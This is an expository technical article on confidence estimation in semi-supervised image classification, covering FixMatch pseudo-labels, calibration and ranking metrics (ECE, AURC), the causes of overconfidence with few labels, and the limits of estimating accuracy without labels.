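# Confidence estimation in semi-supervised image classification with few labels

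## Few labels, many images, and what a confidence score should tell you

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled ones. It is used in image classification because images are cheap to collect but expensive to label. A person has to look at each one, and for a medical scan that person may have to be a doctor. Confidence estimation is a separate task that gives each prediction a number, the confidence score, which should rise with the chance that the prediction is right. It is useful in semi-supervised learning because a model trained on few labels makes many mistakes, and its users have few labels with which to find them.

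The running example is an experiment from *Confidence Estimation Using Unlabeled Data* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2023). It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Li, Hu and Chen kept the labels of 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, about 250 per class, and treated the other 47,500 as unlabelled. Their baseline, a 110-layer network trained on the labelled images alone, classified 71.7% of images correctly. A user would want to know which predictions were among the nearly three in ten that were wrong.

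Unlabelled images can help only if the way images cluster is related to their classes. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) give the usual assumption in *Self-Training* that two examples in the same dense region of the data probably share a class, so the boundary between classes should run through sparse regions. Unlabelled images show where the dense regions are. When the assumption fails, unlabelled images may not improve the model.

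### The default confidence score

For each image, a classification network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the default confidence score. With three classes and logits 3, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model predicts the first class with confidence 0.84.

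This score needs no extra computation. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it with more elaborate scores on several image datasets and under several kinds of change in the data, and found that it performed best overall. However, their classifiers were trained with full sets of labels.

The softmax formula doesn't tie the model's confidence to how often it is right, even though the output looks like a probability. Doubling the three logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the predicted class. Training can inflate logits in this way, especially when labels are few.

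### Pseudo-labels and FixMatch

The oldest way to use unlabelled images is to let the model label them. A classifier learns from the labelled set, predicts classes for the unlabelled images, and then trains on some of those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. It keeps only confident predictions, on the assumption that most mistakes lie near the boundary between classes. Amini and colleagues point out that a very high confidence threshold relies heavily on a confidence measure that the small labelled set may have biased.

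FixMatch is the version of this idea on which much later work builds. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, use 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images in each training step. The labelled images contribute an ordinary classification loss. Each unlabelled image goes through four operations:

1. The procedure makes a weak view of the image, by flipping it left to right half the time and shifting it by up to 12.5% in each direction.
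2. The model classifies the weak view, and its most probable class becomes the pseudo-label.
3. If the largest softmax probability is below 0.95, the image contributes nothing in this step.
4. Otherwise the procedure makes a strong view, with heavy random changes to colour, contrast or geometry and a patch of the image blanked out, and trains the model to predict the pseudo-label from that view.

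Write $q_b$ for the softmax output on the weak view of unlabelled image $b$, $\hat q_b$ for its pseudo-label, $p_b^{\text{strong}}$ for the output on the strong view, $\tau$ for the threshold and $N$ for the number of unlabelled images in the step. The unlabelled part of the loss is then

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max(q_b) \ge \tau\right]\, H\left(\hat q_b,\ p_b^{\text{strong}}\right)$$

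where the bracket equals 1 if the image passes the threshold and 0 if it does not. $H$ is the cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the pseudo-label on the strong view. The total loss is the labelled loss plus $\ell_u$, with equal weight by default. The sum runs over the images that pass but the division is by all $N$, so early in training, when few predictions reach 0.95, the unlabelled images hardly matter. Their influence grows as the model becomes more confident.

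The weak view provides the label, and the model trains on the strong view. If the model gives a class a probability of 0.95 on the weak view, training on that view would teach it little, since the loss is only 0.05. On the strong view, the model may give that class 0.3, for a loss of 1.2, and it has to learn that the distorted picture still shows the same thing. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the strong view with a second weak one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. When they used strong views to produce the labels, training diverged early.

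Adding unlabelled images to the training set can greatly reduce error. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Sohn and colleagues report an average error of 5.1%, against 39.1% for supervised training with the same kind of strong augmentation. Their filter also worked well. At the end of one run with 250 labels, about 98% of the unlabelled images passed the threshold, and 3.5% of the accepted pseudo-labels were wrong.

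The same filter lets through far more mistakes on harder data. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined FixMatch and FlexMatch, a successor with adjustable thresholds, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Predictions with confidence above 90% were right less than 65% of the time, and more than 13% of the pseudo-labels were still wrong late in training. A wrong pseudo-label that passes the threshold becomes a training target and makes the model more confident in the mistake, a process called confirmation bias.

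Semi-supervised methods can now start from large pretrained image models, but the training procedure has changed less. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) finds that these models still benefit from unlabelled images but need a tailored method, and proposes combining several models' predictions into pseudo-labels. In *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) freeze the pretrained network and train only small add-on modules and a classifier. They still take pseudo-labels from weak views, sort them by the largest softmax probability and train on strong views. Because the features are already good, they see the reliability of the pseudo-labels as the main remaining difficulty.

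### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two senses. The first is calibration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence.

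The second is ranking. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, require an ideal score to rank one image below another whenever the model is more likely to be wrong about the first. Only the order matters, so scores of 3, 40 and 1,000 would work as well as probabilities.

A confidence score can be calibrated without ranking right predictions above wrong ones, or the reverse, as Jaeger and colleagues stress. Suppose the model with 71.7% accuracy gave every prediction a confidence of 0.717. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding its mistakes. If it instead gave 0.99 to every right prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one, the ranking would be perfect, but the average confidence would be almost 0.99, far above the accuracy of 0.717. A score that was perfectly calibrated and also separated right from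 wrong completely would have to be 1 for every right prediction and 0 for every wrong one. The largest softmax probability cannot do this, because with ten classes it is never below 0.1.

Fixing calibration therefore doesn't necessarily fix the ranking. If a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the most confident half of the images stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by one fitted number. It can reorder images slightly, because the largest softmax probability also depends on the other logits. On CIFAR-100, it consistently improved calibration for three different networks but barely changed the quality of the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the predictions, improved the ranking most.

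Which property matters depends on how the score is used. A system that passes its least confident fifth of images to a person needs only a ranking. So does active learning, which uses the model's confidence to choose the images a person should label next. Li and colleagues, for instance, began with 1,000 labels and at each stage added labels for the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence. A user who wants at most 5% errors among the accepted predictions needs labelled images to find the right cut-off, but still doesn't need calibration, because the cut-off can be any value of the score.

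Calibration becomes necessary once somebody reads the confidence score as a probability. A doctor who sees "90%" beside a diagnosis will take it to mean one error in ten, and anyone weighing the harm of a mistake against the trouble of a second opinion needs to know how likely a mistake is. FixMatch depends on both the ranking and the scale of its scores. The ranking determines which images pass first, but because the threshold is fixed at 0.95, the scale determines how many pass. Doubling the logits, as in the example above, would raise an image's score from 0.84 to 0.98 and take it past the threshold with no new evidence about its class.

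### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the share of right predictions in each bin with the bin's average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. For example, suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.16. The second has 40, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.116. This estimate is unreliable when there are only a few test images.

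In the running example, Li and colleagues measured an ECE of 20.2% for the softmax baseline, which had an accuracy of 71.7%. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 92%. A low ECE does not prove that a confidence score is useful, since assigning every image a score of 0.717, equal to the model's accuracy, would give an ECE of zero.

### Measuring ranking

Measures of ranking start from a model that may abstain. Coverage is the share of images on which it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Sort the $n$ predictions from most to least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the model answers on the first $k$ images,

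$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad r_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected error rate when the coverage is chosen at random.

Five predictions are enough to work it by hand. In order of falling confidence they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

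| Images answered | Coverage | Latest prediction | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | wrong | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 80% | right | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | wrong | 2 | 2/5 |

The risks sum to 0.983, and a fifth of that is 0.197. Some of this is unavoidable, because two of the five predictions are wrong and at full coverage every ordering has a risk of 2/5. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of the best possible ordering, the one with all the right predictions first. With $w$ wrong predictions among $n$,

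$$\text{AURC}^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\frac{i}{n-w+i}, \qquad \text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}$$

The best ordering of the five predictions has risks 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, so its AURC is 0.13. The excess over this value, or E-AURC, is 0.067, and all of it comes from ranking a wrong prediction third and a right one fourth.

The calculation differs slightly between papers. For large samples, Geifman and colleagues replace the sum for the best ordering with the approximation $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the error rate at full coverage. The sum and the approximation agreed to within 0.00002 on 10,000 images, but for the five predictions here the approximation gives 0.094 instead of 0.13. Jaeger and colleagues compute AURC with trapezoids between neighbouring points of the curve instead of a plain average, which also changes the result on very small samples.

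In the running case, the softmax baseline had an AURC of 0.110 and an E-AURC of 0.065. A random ordering would have an expected AURC equal to the error rate, 0.283, and the best ordering would have 0.044. The softmax score was badly calibrated but ranked the predictions fairly well, closing a little under three quarters of the gap between random and perfect. An E-AURC of zero is seldom a realistic target, because the best ordering depends on knowing which predictions were wrong. Some images are ambiguous, and no score computed from the image alone could be used to predict which of those the model will get wrong.

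AURC also falls when accuracy rises, even if the score separates correct from incorrect predictions no better than before. Perfect orderings of five predictions have an AURC of 0.13 with two errors and 0.04 with one. This does no harm when comparing two scores on the same model's predictions, since the errors are identical. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends AURC for comparing different models as well, and Jaeger and colleagues explain why one might want accuracy in the measure. A method that changes training can add errors that are easy to spot, which would improve its result on a pure ranking measure. AURC is suited to comparing how many unnoticed mistakes whole systems make, and E-AURC to the narrower question of how well a score orders a given model's predictions.

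E-AURC still depends partly on accuracy. When Li and colleagues raised the number of labels from 2,500 to 10,000, the baseline's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 84.9% and its E-AURC fell from 0.065 to 0.025. The E-AURC of a random ordering would also have fallen, from about 0.24 to 0.14, because there were fewer errors to misplace. As a share of that random value, the softmax score's E-AURC fell from 27% to 18%. The ranking therefore improved with more labels, but by less than the raw E-AURC figures suggest.

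## Why few labels make a model overconfident

With few labels, a model can become overconfident in two ways. It can fit its labelled images until it predicts their labels with near certainty, without learning enough to classify new images as accurately. It can also train on its own predictions, which makes it more confident in them whether or not they are right. The first problem does not require unlabelled images, so it is easiest to see in a model trained only on labelled ones.

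### Fitting a small labelled set

If a model gives the true class of a labelled image the probability $p_y$, the classification loss is $-\ln p_y$. Training on the image raises the logit of the true class, and the gradient for that logit has size $1 - p_y$. This is 0.16 when the model gives the true class 0.84, and 0.02 when it gives 0.98, but it never reaches zero. A model that already classifies every labelled image correctly can therefore lower its loss further by making its logits larger. With only 2,500 labelled images, a deep network can classify them all correctly early in training, and much of the remaining training can then go towards raising its confidence. Li and colleagues point out that training fits the model to the training set, not to the distribution the images come from.

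Their softmax baseline, with one network trained on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, shows the effect of adding labels. The third and fourth columns below give the measured accuracy and ECE. The fifth gives their sum, which equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

| Data | Labels | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | ECE ÷ error rate |
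|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 71.7% | 20.2% | 92% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 79.5% | 14.7% | 94% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 84.9% | 11.0% | 96% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 94.1% | 4.5% | 99% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 29.2% | 31.9% | 61% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 42.5% | 32.7% | 75% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 54.6% | 24.3% | 79% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 75.3% | 12.7% | 88% | 51% |

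The last column divides ECE by the error rate. A model that gave every prediction a confidence of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so this ratio shows how close a model comes to the worst overconfidence possible at its accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 20.2% with 2,500 labels to 4.5% with the full set, which has twenty times as many. It fell because accuracy rose much more than the model's implied confidence, which went from 92% to 99%. The ratio in the last column hardly changed. The model trained with 2,500 labels was almost as confident as the one trained on the full set but was wrong nearly five times as often.

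On CIFAR-100, ECE rose slightly when the number of labels increased from 2,500 to 5,000, because confidence rose by about 14 points and accuracy by 13. With 25 labels per class, the model's implied confidence was only 61%, but that was still twice its accuracy.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of having few labels from the effect of training on each one more often. To ensure that every baseline converged, Li and colleagues trained for 2,700 passes through the data with 2,500 labels, and for 300 passes with 50,000. Training therefore had nine times as many chances to raise the logits for each image in the small set. Others who train on few labels are likely to do something similar, so the measured overconfidence is realistic, but shorter training might have reduced it.

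Having fewer labels can also worsen calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation model, which classifies every pixel, to outline skin lesions. When they cut the labelled images from 2,000 to 125, the average overlap between predicted and true outlines fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, but ECE rose from 4.7% to 6.5% and AURC more than doubled, from 0.016 to 0.034.

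### How the pseudo-label loss raises confidence

Unlabelled images add a second source of overconfidence. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) traced it to the pseudo-label loss. The derivation splits the unlabelled images by whether the model predicts the same class on the weak and strong views.

Take the FixMatch loss from the previous section and keep only the images that pass the threshold. Let $A$ be the images on which the two views agree and $D$ those on which they disagree, and write $p_{b,k}$ for the probability of class $k$ on the strong view of image $b$. Then

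$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\left[\ \sum_{b \in D} -\ln p_{b,\hat q_b} \;+\; \sum_{b \in A} -\ln p_{b,\hat q_b}\right]$$

On a disagreeing image, the loss works as a correction. The weak view supplies a class that the model did not choose on the strong view, and training moves the strong view towards it. On an agreeing image, the pseudo-label $\hat q_b$ is already the most probable class on the strong view, so

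$$-\ln p_{b,\hat q_b} = -\ln \max_k\, p_{b,k}$$

The right-hand side is the min-entropy of the strong-view prediction, a measure of uncertainty that depends only on the highest class probability and is zero when that probability is 1. The formula no longer contains the pseudo-label, so training gives the model no new information about which class is right and only makes it more confident in the class it already predicts.

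Mishra and colleagues examined FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch (which adjusts its threshold to the model's recent confidence). In all three, after some iterations, the model's predictions for the weakly and strongly augmented views agreed on more than 80% of the images selected for training.

Min-entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, the more familiar measure of uncertainty. Mishra and colleagues argue that lowering min-entropy does more damage, because it pushes harder on predictions that are still uncertain. This is easy to check with two classes. Let $p$ be the probability of the favoured class and $z$ its lead in logits over the other, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The push on $z$ under each measure is

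$$-\frac{dH_{\min}}{dz} = 1-p, \qquad -\frac{dH_{\text{Shannon}}}{dz} = p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Confidence $p$ | Push under min-entropy | Push under Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

At $p = 0.55$ the model is almost undecided, and min-entropy pushes it towards its current guess nine times as hard as Shannon entropy does. The weaker push from Shannon entropy would leave time for training on the labelled images to resolve such cases. According to Mishra and colleagues, min-entropy makes the model confident early in training, and its early errors are hard to undo.

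### How far the min-entropy argument goes

FixMatch's threshold limits this argument. FixMatch trains on an unlabelled image only if the model's confidence on the weak view is at least 0.95, so a prediction of 0.55 can occur only on the strong view. The large update then removes uncertainty that the distortion caused in an image the model already classifies confidently. Few images pass the threshold early in training, so the claim about early guesses fits FlexMatch and FreeMatch better, because their lower thresholds let in more images at that stage.

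The comparison with Shannon entropy also reverses above a confidence of about 0.78, where minimizing Shannon entropy raises confidence more strongly. Minimizing min-entropy has the stronger effect only on difficult strongly augmented views, where the model's confidence is below that level.

When a model classifies a labelled image correctly, the loss $-\ln p_y$ is also the min-entropy of its prediction, and it pushes up the predicted class's logit with the same strength, $1-p$. The two causes of overconfidence therefore share a mechanism. When the target puts all the probability on one class, larger logits keep lowering the loss. Pseudo-labels extend this effect to many more images, seven unlabelled for every labelled one in FixMatch's default setting, and to wrong predictions as well as right ones.

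Measurements do show logits growing. On STL-10, a set of object photographs in ten classes with a large unlabelled pool, Mishra and colleagues compared a model trained only on labels with one that also used pseudo-labels. With pseudo-labels, the largest wrong-class logits for images of one class rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5, and the whole range of logits widened from roughly [−7, 10] to roughly [−10, 15]. With 40 labels on STL-10, FreeMatch's ECE was lower at the start of training than later. Adding a penalty on large gaps between the logits of agreeing images lowered ECE for all three methods, which also supports the diagnosis.

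### Confirmation bias

Training corrects a wrong prediction on a labelled image but can reinforce one on an unlabelled image. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.7. If the image is labelled, training pushes the logits towards the true class with a strength of 0.7. Now suppose the image is unlabelled, and the model predicts the wrong class on the weak view with enough confidence to pass the threshold. If the model gives that class 0.7 on the strong view, training pushes the logits towards it with a strength of 0.3, and the model is likely to be more confident in the mistake the next time the image comes up.

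Liu, Li and Tan (2019), in *Decoupled Certainty Driven Consistency Loss for Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe the same asymmetry in methods that train one model to match the predictions of another. Later training steps can correct a mistake on a labelled image, but a mistake on an unlabelled one can persist because there is no true label to correct it. If the unlabelled loss outweighs the labelled one, the model can get stuck and learn nothing useful, so many methods give the unlabelled loss a small weight at first and raise it gradually. They consider this insufficient because the weight is the same for reliable and unreliable predictions.

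In *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, four per class. UDA resembles FixMatch but uses sharpened probabilities as its target instead of a single class. Both learned well at first, but then their average confidence on the unlabelled images kept rising while the share of correct labels among the accepted pseudo-labels fell, and test accuracy dropped. Near its best accuracy, FixMatch was right on 56.4% of test images, with an ECE of 36.6%. UDA was right on 44.0%, with an ECE of 49.1%.

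The threshold then offers little protection, because it relies on the same confidence that training has inflated. This fits the CIFAR-100 results of Rahman and colleagues described earlier, in which accuracy was at least 25 points below confidence for predictions with confidence above 90%.

### How unmodified methods behave

Rahman and colleagues also report the broadest measurements for networks trained from scratch. The table shows their averages over three runs of ordinary FixMatch on the four small datasets, and their result on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. SVHN contains photographs of digits from house numbers.

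| Data | Labels per class | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 7.3% | 5.4% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 4.3% | 2.7% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 44.5% | 35.9% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 29.9% | 21.2% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 22.9% | 15.7% | 69% |
| STL-10 | 4 | 36.3% | 32.7% | 90% |
| STL-10 | 100 | 6.2% | 4.2% | 68% |
| SVHN | 4 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 28% |
| SVHN | 100 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 54% |
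| ImageNet | about 128 | 43.5% | 9.4% | 22% |

On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, fewer labels raised both the error rate and the ratio. With four labels per class on STL-10, FixMatch was wrong on more than a third of the images and nearly as overconfident as a model with that error rate can be. The CIFAR-100 figures seem reliable, since Loh and colleagues measured almost the same ECE with 400 labels. Results on CIFAR-10 vary more, as Rahman and colleagues found an ECE of 2.9% for FixMatch with 250 labels, while Loh and colleagues found 5.1%.

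Other ways of selecting pseudo-labels did not remove the problem. SoftMatch gives less confident pseudo-labels a smaller weight instead of discarding those below a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-100 with 4, 25 and 100 labels per class, its ECE was 26.4%, 19.6% and 15.3%. This is clearly lower than FixMatch's ECE with 4 labels per class and about the same with 25 and 100. FlexMatch's ECE was 31.5%, 29.5% and 18.6%.

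On SVHN with four labels per class, FlexMatch had an ECE of 10.2% and an error rate of 7.9%. Overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE above the error rate, so either FlexMatch was underconfident on some predictions or the two figures come from different points in training. A high ECE is not enough to show that a model is overconfident, because ECE does not distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low.

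The clearest exception to the general pattern is SVHN, where FixMatch had an ECE near 1% with only 40 labels in total. Low error explains part of this, because a model that is wrong on 3.7% of images cannot be very overconfident on average. But the ECE was also only 28% of the error rate, and it would have been 100% if FixMatch had been fully certain of every prediction.

ImageNet is a different kind of exception. FixMatch made about as many errors there as on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, yet its ECE was only about a quarter as large. Rahman and colleagues used a tenth of ImageNet's labels, or around 128,000 labeled images. These are harder for a network to fit than the 400 from CIFAR-100, so the first cause of overconfidence is probably weaker. But the network, the number of classes and the training also differed.

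Pseudo-labels can improve calibration overall by preventing mistakes. On STL-10, Rahman and colleagues measured an error rate of 34.4% and an ECE of 24.1% for a supervised model, compared with 6.2% and 4.2% for FixMatch with 100 labels per class. With the running example's 2,500 CIFAR-10 labels, Loh and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.9% for FixMatch. Li and colleagues measured 20.2% for a softmax baseline, but with a different network. On CIFAR-100, however, Mishra and colleagues found that all three pseudo-label methods were more accurate than a supervised baseline but worse calibrated. The net effect depends on whether training removes mistakes faster than it raises confidence in those that remain.

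When Loh and colleagues varied FixMatch's threshold on CIFAR-100, the more accurate models tended to have a lower ECE. They take this as a sign that good calibration improves learning, which is plausible given how training on 400 labels progresses. But accuracy and ECE would be partly correlated anyway, because a model that makes fewer errors has less room to be overconfident.

MixMatch, an older method, avoids much of the overconfidence but is less accurate. It averages the model's predictions over several views of an image and trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. The targets usually spread probability over more than one class, so training does not keep pushing the logits higher in the same way. Mishra and colleagues found MixMatch surprisingly well calibrated and suggest that the averaging and blending are likely reasons. But with 200 labels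 on CIFAR-100, it misclassified 37.7% of images, compared with 31.3% for FixMatch and 23.9% for FreeMatch. With 20 labels on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, it misclassified 28.8%, compared with 4.7% for FreeMatch.

### What pretrained models change

Pretraining reduces overconfidence a good deal, mainly by reducing errors. Mishra and colleagues started from a small pretrained vision transformer. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, FixMatch had an error rate of about 19.5%, less than half its rate when trained from scratch. The paper reports its ECE as 13.5% in one comparison and 15.8% in another, against about 36% from scratch. FlexMatch and FreeMatch had ECEs just under 12%. The architecture also changed, so pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

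FixMatch was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. At 400 labels, its ECE was between 69% and 80% of its error rate, not far below the 81% for training from scratch. With 200 labels, or two per class, most of the overconfidence returned, as the error rate rose to 31.3% and ECE to 27.8%, which is 89% of the error rate.

Results with very few labels also vary greatly from run to run, so a single run with low ECE is weak evidence that using a pretrained model has solved overconfidence. For FixMatch on EuroSAT with 20 labels, the average ECE over three runs was 8.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

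Overconfidence also depends on how much of the pretrained model is adapted. *ULFine* (2025) compares two ways of adapting a model on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Training only a linear classifier on the model's features produced many wrong pseudo-labels. Light fine-tuning, which also adapts a small part of the model, produced far fewer, but the model was more confident in them, so a confidence threshold is less likely to catch them.

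A low ECE can hide overconfidence. In *CW-BASS v2*, Tarubinga (2026) compared two segmentation models, one built on DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, and the other on the older ResNet-50. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, the DINOv2 model had an ECE of 0.7% and the ResNet-50 model 2.4%, though the comparison is less fair because the ResNet-50 model was only partly trained. The DINOv2 model gave 98% of pixels a confidence of at least 0.95 and was usually right about them. It was markedly overconfident on the other 2%, but these pixels were too few to affect its ECE much.

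On ADE20K, a dataset of more varied scenes, even the confident predictions were less reliable. Tarubinga found that, on labelled images kept out of training, only 89.3% of the pixels to which the DINOv2 model gave a confidence of at least 0.95 were right. On the labelled images used for training, the figure was 98.4%, so a check on those images would not have revealed the overconfidence. Pretraining therefore does not remove the first cause of overconfidence, which is that the model fits its labelled images better than new ones.

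Pretraining may remove the need for a pseudo-label loss, the second cause of overconfidence. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* tested FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and a more recent method on DINOv2 and on CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text. Across twelve settings, fine-tuning on the labels alone often matched or beat these methods in accuracy. The study did not measure calibration, so it does not show whether the simpler models are also less overconfident. A linear classifier on frozen features did well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but errors will remain common on tasks such as grading retinal scans and counting objects in synthetic scenes, where it reached only 30% to 41% accuracy.

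## What can be known about correctness without labels

Inflated confidence would do less harm if users could measure how often the model is right and correct for the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. But checking whether a prediction is correct requires a true label, and in semi-supervised learning there are few labels and the model has usually trained on all of them.

### Reusing the training labels

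A deep network's accuracy on its labelled training images does not show how accurate it is on other images, because it can fit the labelled ones completely. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), for example, training stops only when accuracy on the training set reaches 100%.

Once a classifier has fitted its labels, the labelled images are useless for learning what its mistakes look like. Suppose someone marks the classifier's prediction on each of the 2,500 labelled images in the running example as right or wrong, then trains a second model to predict the mark. All 2,500 marks are "right", so the second model learns to predict "right" every time. The bias towards "right" remains when the fit is imperfect, as it was for Tarubinga's segmentation model.

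### Holding labels back

Keeping some labelled images out of training removes this bias but leaves a small sample. If the true accuracy is $a$ and the sample has $n$ images drawn at random, the measured accuracy falls within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

of the truth about 95% of the time. For a model with 80% accuracy, this gives the following margins.

| Held-out labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
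| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 250 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

With 50 labels, a model that is right 80% of the time could easily appear to be right 70% or 90% of the time. Estimating its accuracy to within two percentage points takes more than 1,500 labels, almost four times as many as Loh and colleagues had for training on CIFAR-100.

Overall accuracy is the easiest thing to measure. If a classifier labels about 80% of 50 held-out images correctly, only about ten are mistakes, so any judgement about whether mistakes receive low confidence rests on those ten. Measuring calibration requires the accuracy at each level of confidence, and an accuracy of 80% estimated from a bin of ten images has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Holding out labels also leaves fewer for training, which matters most when there are only four per class.

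### Two worlds with the same images

Unlabelled images are plentiful, but the model's outputs on them cannot by themselves show which predictions are wrong, no matter how many outputs there are or how closely they are examined. A simple construction shows why.

Suppose a collection contains cats and dogs, and 5% of the images form a separate cluster with no labelled image in it. The model predicts "cat" for the whole cluster with confidence 0.99. It gives every other image a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of them. Worlds A and B differ only in that the images in the cluster are cats in A and dogs in B.

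| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 76% |
| ECE | 0.05% | 4.95% |
| Error rate among the most confident 5% | 0% | 100% |

Both worlds have the same images and the same labelled set, so training with the same random seed produces the same model, with the same logits, predictions at every epoch and responses to augmentation. Retraining the model a hundred times would also give the same hundred models in both worlds. Any procedure that uses only this information must return the same accuracy estimate for both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 78.5%, which is 2.5 points off in each.

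The assumption that images in a dense region share a class does not help here, because it holds in both worlds. It implies that the cluster has one class but not which one. A single label from the cluster would identify that class.

If images are chosen for labeling at random, each label misses a cluster containing 5% of the images with probability 0.95, so 40 labels all miss it with probability $0.95^{40}$, or 13%. In a collection made up of 20 such clusters, 40 labels would miss two or three clusters on average. A 95% chance of getting at least one label in a given cluster requires 59 labels if the cluster contains 5% of the images, and about 300 if it contains 1%. Labeling the same number of images from every class ensures that no class is missing, but a class can contain several clusters, such as cats photographed indoors and cats photographed in snow, and some of these may still have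 no label.

### When the unlabelled images come from elsewhere

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, study shifted data, where the labelled images come from one distribution, the source, and the unlabelled images from another, the target. Let $p_s(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of images and labels in the source, $p_t(x)$ the distribution of images in the target, and $p_t(y \mid x)$ the probability of each label given a target image. Their Proposition 1 assumes that $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ are known exactly, as if from infinite data. They prove that, without further assumptions, a classifier's accuracy on the target can be identified if and only if these two distributions determine $p_t(y \mid x)$ uniquely.

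Anyone who knows $p_t(y \mid x)$ can compute a classifier's accuracy by averaging the probability that each prediction is right. Conversely, suppose two different versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$ both fit what is known. Take a classifier that predicts, for each image, the class whose probability under the first version exceeds its probability under the second by the most. Its accuracy differs between the two versions, so the data do not determine it. The proposition is about arbitrary classifiers, and a particular classifier may happen to have the same accuracy under both versions.

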